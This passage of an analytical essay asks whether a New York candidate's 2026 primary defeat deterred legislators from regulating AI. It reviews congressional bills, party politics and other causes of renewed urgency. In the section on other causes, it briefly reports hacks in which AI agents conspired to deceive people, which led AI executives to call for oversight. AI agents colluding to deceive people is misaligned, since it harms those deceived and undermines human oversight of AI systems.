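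Congress did not pass a general AI law before the election. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted AI companies to regulate themselves and rejected a moratorium on development because he feared losing ground to China, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately." By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Republican leaders had opposed most regulation long before the June primary, so the lack of a law isn't evidence that Bores's defeat scared legislators.

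Legislators also face pressure from companies that say they support regulation. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Because members of Congress often rely on drafts from companies that know the subject better than they do, a federal bill could end up weaker than its sponsors wanted without anyone running an attack ad.

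### AI as a subject in close races

Bores had also said that Democratic leaders were advising candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. If they gave that advice, some prominent Democrats ignored it. Abdul El-Sayed released his AI platform in Michigan on June 29, six days after Bores lost. Senator Jon Ossoff said at a rally in September that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and lead the world toward an AI treaty, Colvin reported. Ossoff was seeking reelection in Georgia, which Trump won in 2024.

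Democrats also bought $4 million in ads on AI against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). Published a day later, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described AI anxiety as a rallying cry for the party's next presidential campaign.

By late October, Democratic strategists thought campaigning on AI could win votes in some of the places where Bores had expected them to avoid the issue. But attacking an opponent over AI commits a candidate to very little. A candidate who won with such ads might still decline to sponsor an incident-reporting bill, especially if Leading the Future or another group offered to help with the next campaign.

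### What the new majority has promised

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Reuters reported on their AI plans, and Wilkins (2026) summarized them the next day in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. The plans include protecting residents from energy prices driven up by data centers, and a bill to define how product liability law applies to AI companies. Wilkins attributes a record fall in the Nasdaq to fear of the coming rules. Share prices can fall for many reasons, but if Wilkins is right, investors did not expect the industry's super PACs to block those rules.

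Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke more cautiously of "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation. Leading the Future uses very similar language, so it is hard to tell from a promise like hers how strict the rules would be.

Trahan has been more specific. Her revised FRONTIER Act would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest AI labs. Developers would have to report near misses and serious incidents, and the government could order them to correct a problem or pause a model if they failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. These provisions are close to those in the early version of the RAISE Act, for which Leading the Future had attacked Bores. The power to pause a model resembles the release ban that Bores lost in Albany. The rule on near misses might also cover the theft of a model's weights before anyone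 came to harm, which New York's final law does not cover.

A sponsor who feared the industry would have left these clauses out. Trahan wrote that safety and transparency requirements had once seemed the best she could hope for and were now "table stakes." But she represents a district in Massachusetts, where few Republicans win, and she wrote after an election that had gone badly for the industry's super PACs. A member from a more competitive district might still leave these clauses out.

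Members further to the left want stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the Senate "are beginning to wake up." Some Republicans have joined Democrats in the caucus, though joining a caucus is much less risky than leading work on a bill.

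President Trump is a bigger obstacle to AI regulation than fear of super PACs. He has called the warnings about AI a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail it needs, Colvin reported. NPR's McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the prospect of a veto as a reason for Congress to pass light rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light rules anyway, but the Democrats do fall far short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto. A bill that Trump would sign might well include some of the preemption Scalise wanted. If Congress passes a weak law in 2027, the veto will be a more obvious explanation than Bores's defeat.

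### Other causes of the change

Between June and December, legislators became more willing to talk about regulating AI. The Manhattan primary is one possible reason, but several others fit the timing better.

More capable models had already changed the debate by early July. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them, especially since powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable had raised concern about the risks. Carson had just spent millions on Bores and called the result a strategic victory, so he had good reason to credit the race for the new bills. That makes his emphasis on the models more convincing.

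The largest jump in attention came in September. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business called for more government oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents had conspired to deceive people, according to Colvin. NPR dated Congress's "new urgency" to the week of these warnings, nearly three months after the primary. Bores told Gioino on September 15 that the urgency had "changed a lot in the past week." The warnings also lowered the political risk of supporting regulation, because a legislator could now answer an attack from the industry by quoting its own chief executives.

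The White House had already issued an executive order in June calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order did not require licenses, and Trump later dismissed the warnings about AI. But because the administration wanted to examine models before release, it was easier for a Republican such as Obernolte to support testing.

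The change of party control explains much of what has happened since November 3. A new majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so Democrats would have announced plans for AI legislation no matter who had won in Manhattan. Trahan credits the voters who backed limits on data centers and told exit pollsters that AI and data centers had influenced their choice. Wiener based his case on the danger of self-improving AI. Neither mentioned Bores's race as a reason to act.

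### Deterrence, encouragement or neither

Bores had predicted a chilling effect in "every statehouse and every congressional office," which proved too sweeping. Within six months, two governors who had weakened or vetoed AI bills wanted to do more, and leading sponsors in Congress were asking for tougher rules than New York had adopted.

This growth could still hide a smaller deterrent effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 legislators were planning strict AI bills for 2027. The attacks on Bores frighten ten of them into giving up, and the warnings in September persuade 40 others to write bills. Legislatures would then receive 80 bills instead of 50, and nobody would notice the ten that were dropped. Those missing bills might matter a good deal if they came from states where nobody else was willing to write one.

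The case that Bores's campaign encouraged legislators is weaker than his supporters suggest. No sponsor appears to have said that his close finish or money from Carson's network persuaded them to write a bill. The network did give legislators a practical reason for confidence. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of "AI security and accountability," Jenkins reported. Members who had seen what the network spent on Bores had reason to take that offer seriously, although by late October the network had reported spending in far fewer races than Carson had planned.

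The evidence suggests that the primary had little effect on legislators' public conduct in either direction, and that the events of the autumn mattered far more. It is still unknown whether the primary discouraged legislators who might otherwise have written AI bills. The state sessions that open in January will offer a better test. Leading the Future attacked Bores only after he ran for Congress, so if his defeat frightened people, state legislators who hope to run for Congress should be less willing to lead on AI bills than colleagues who plan to stay in the legislature.
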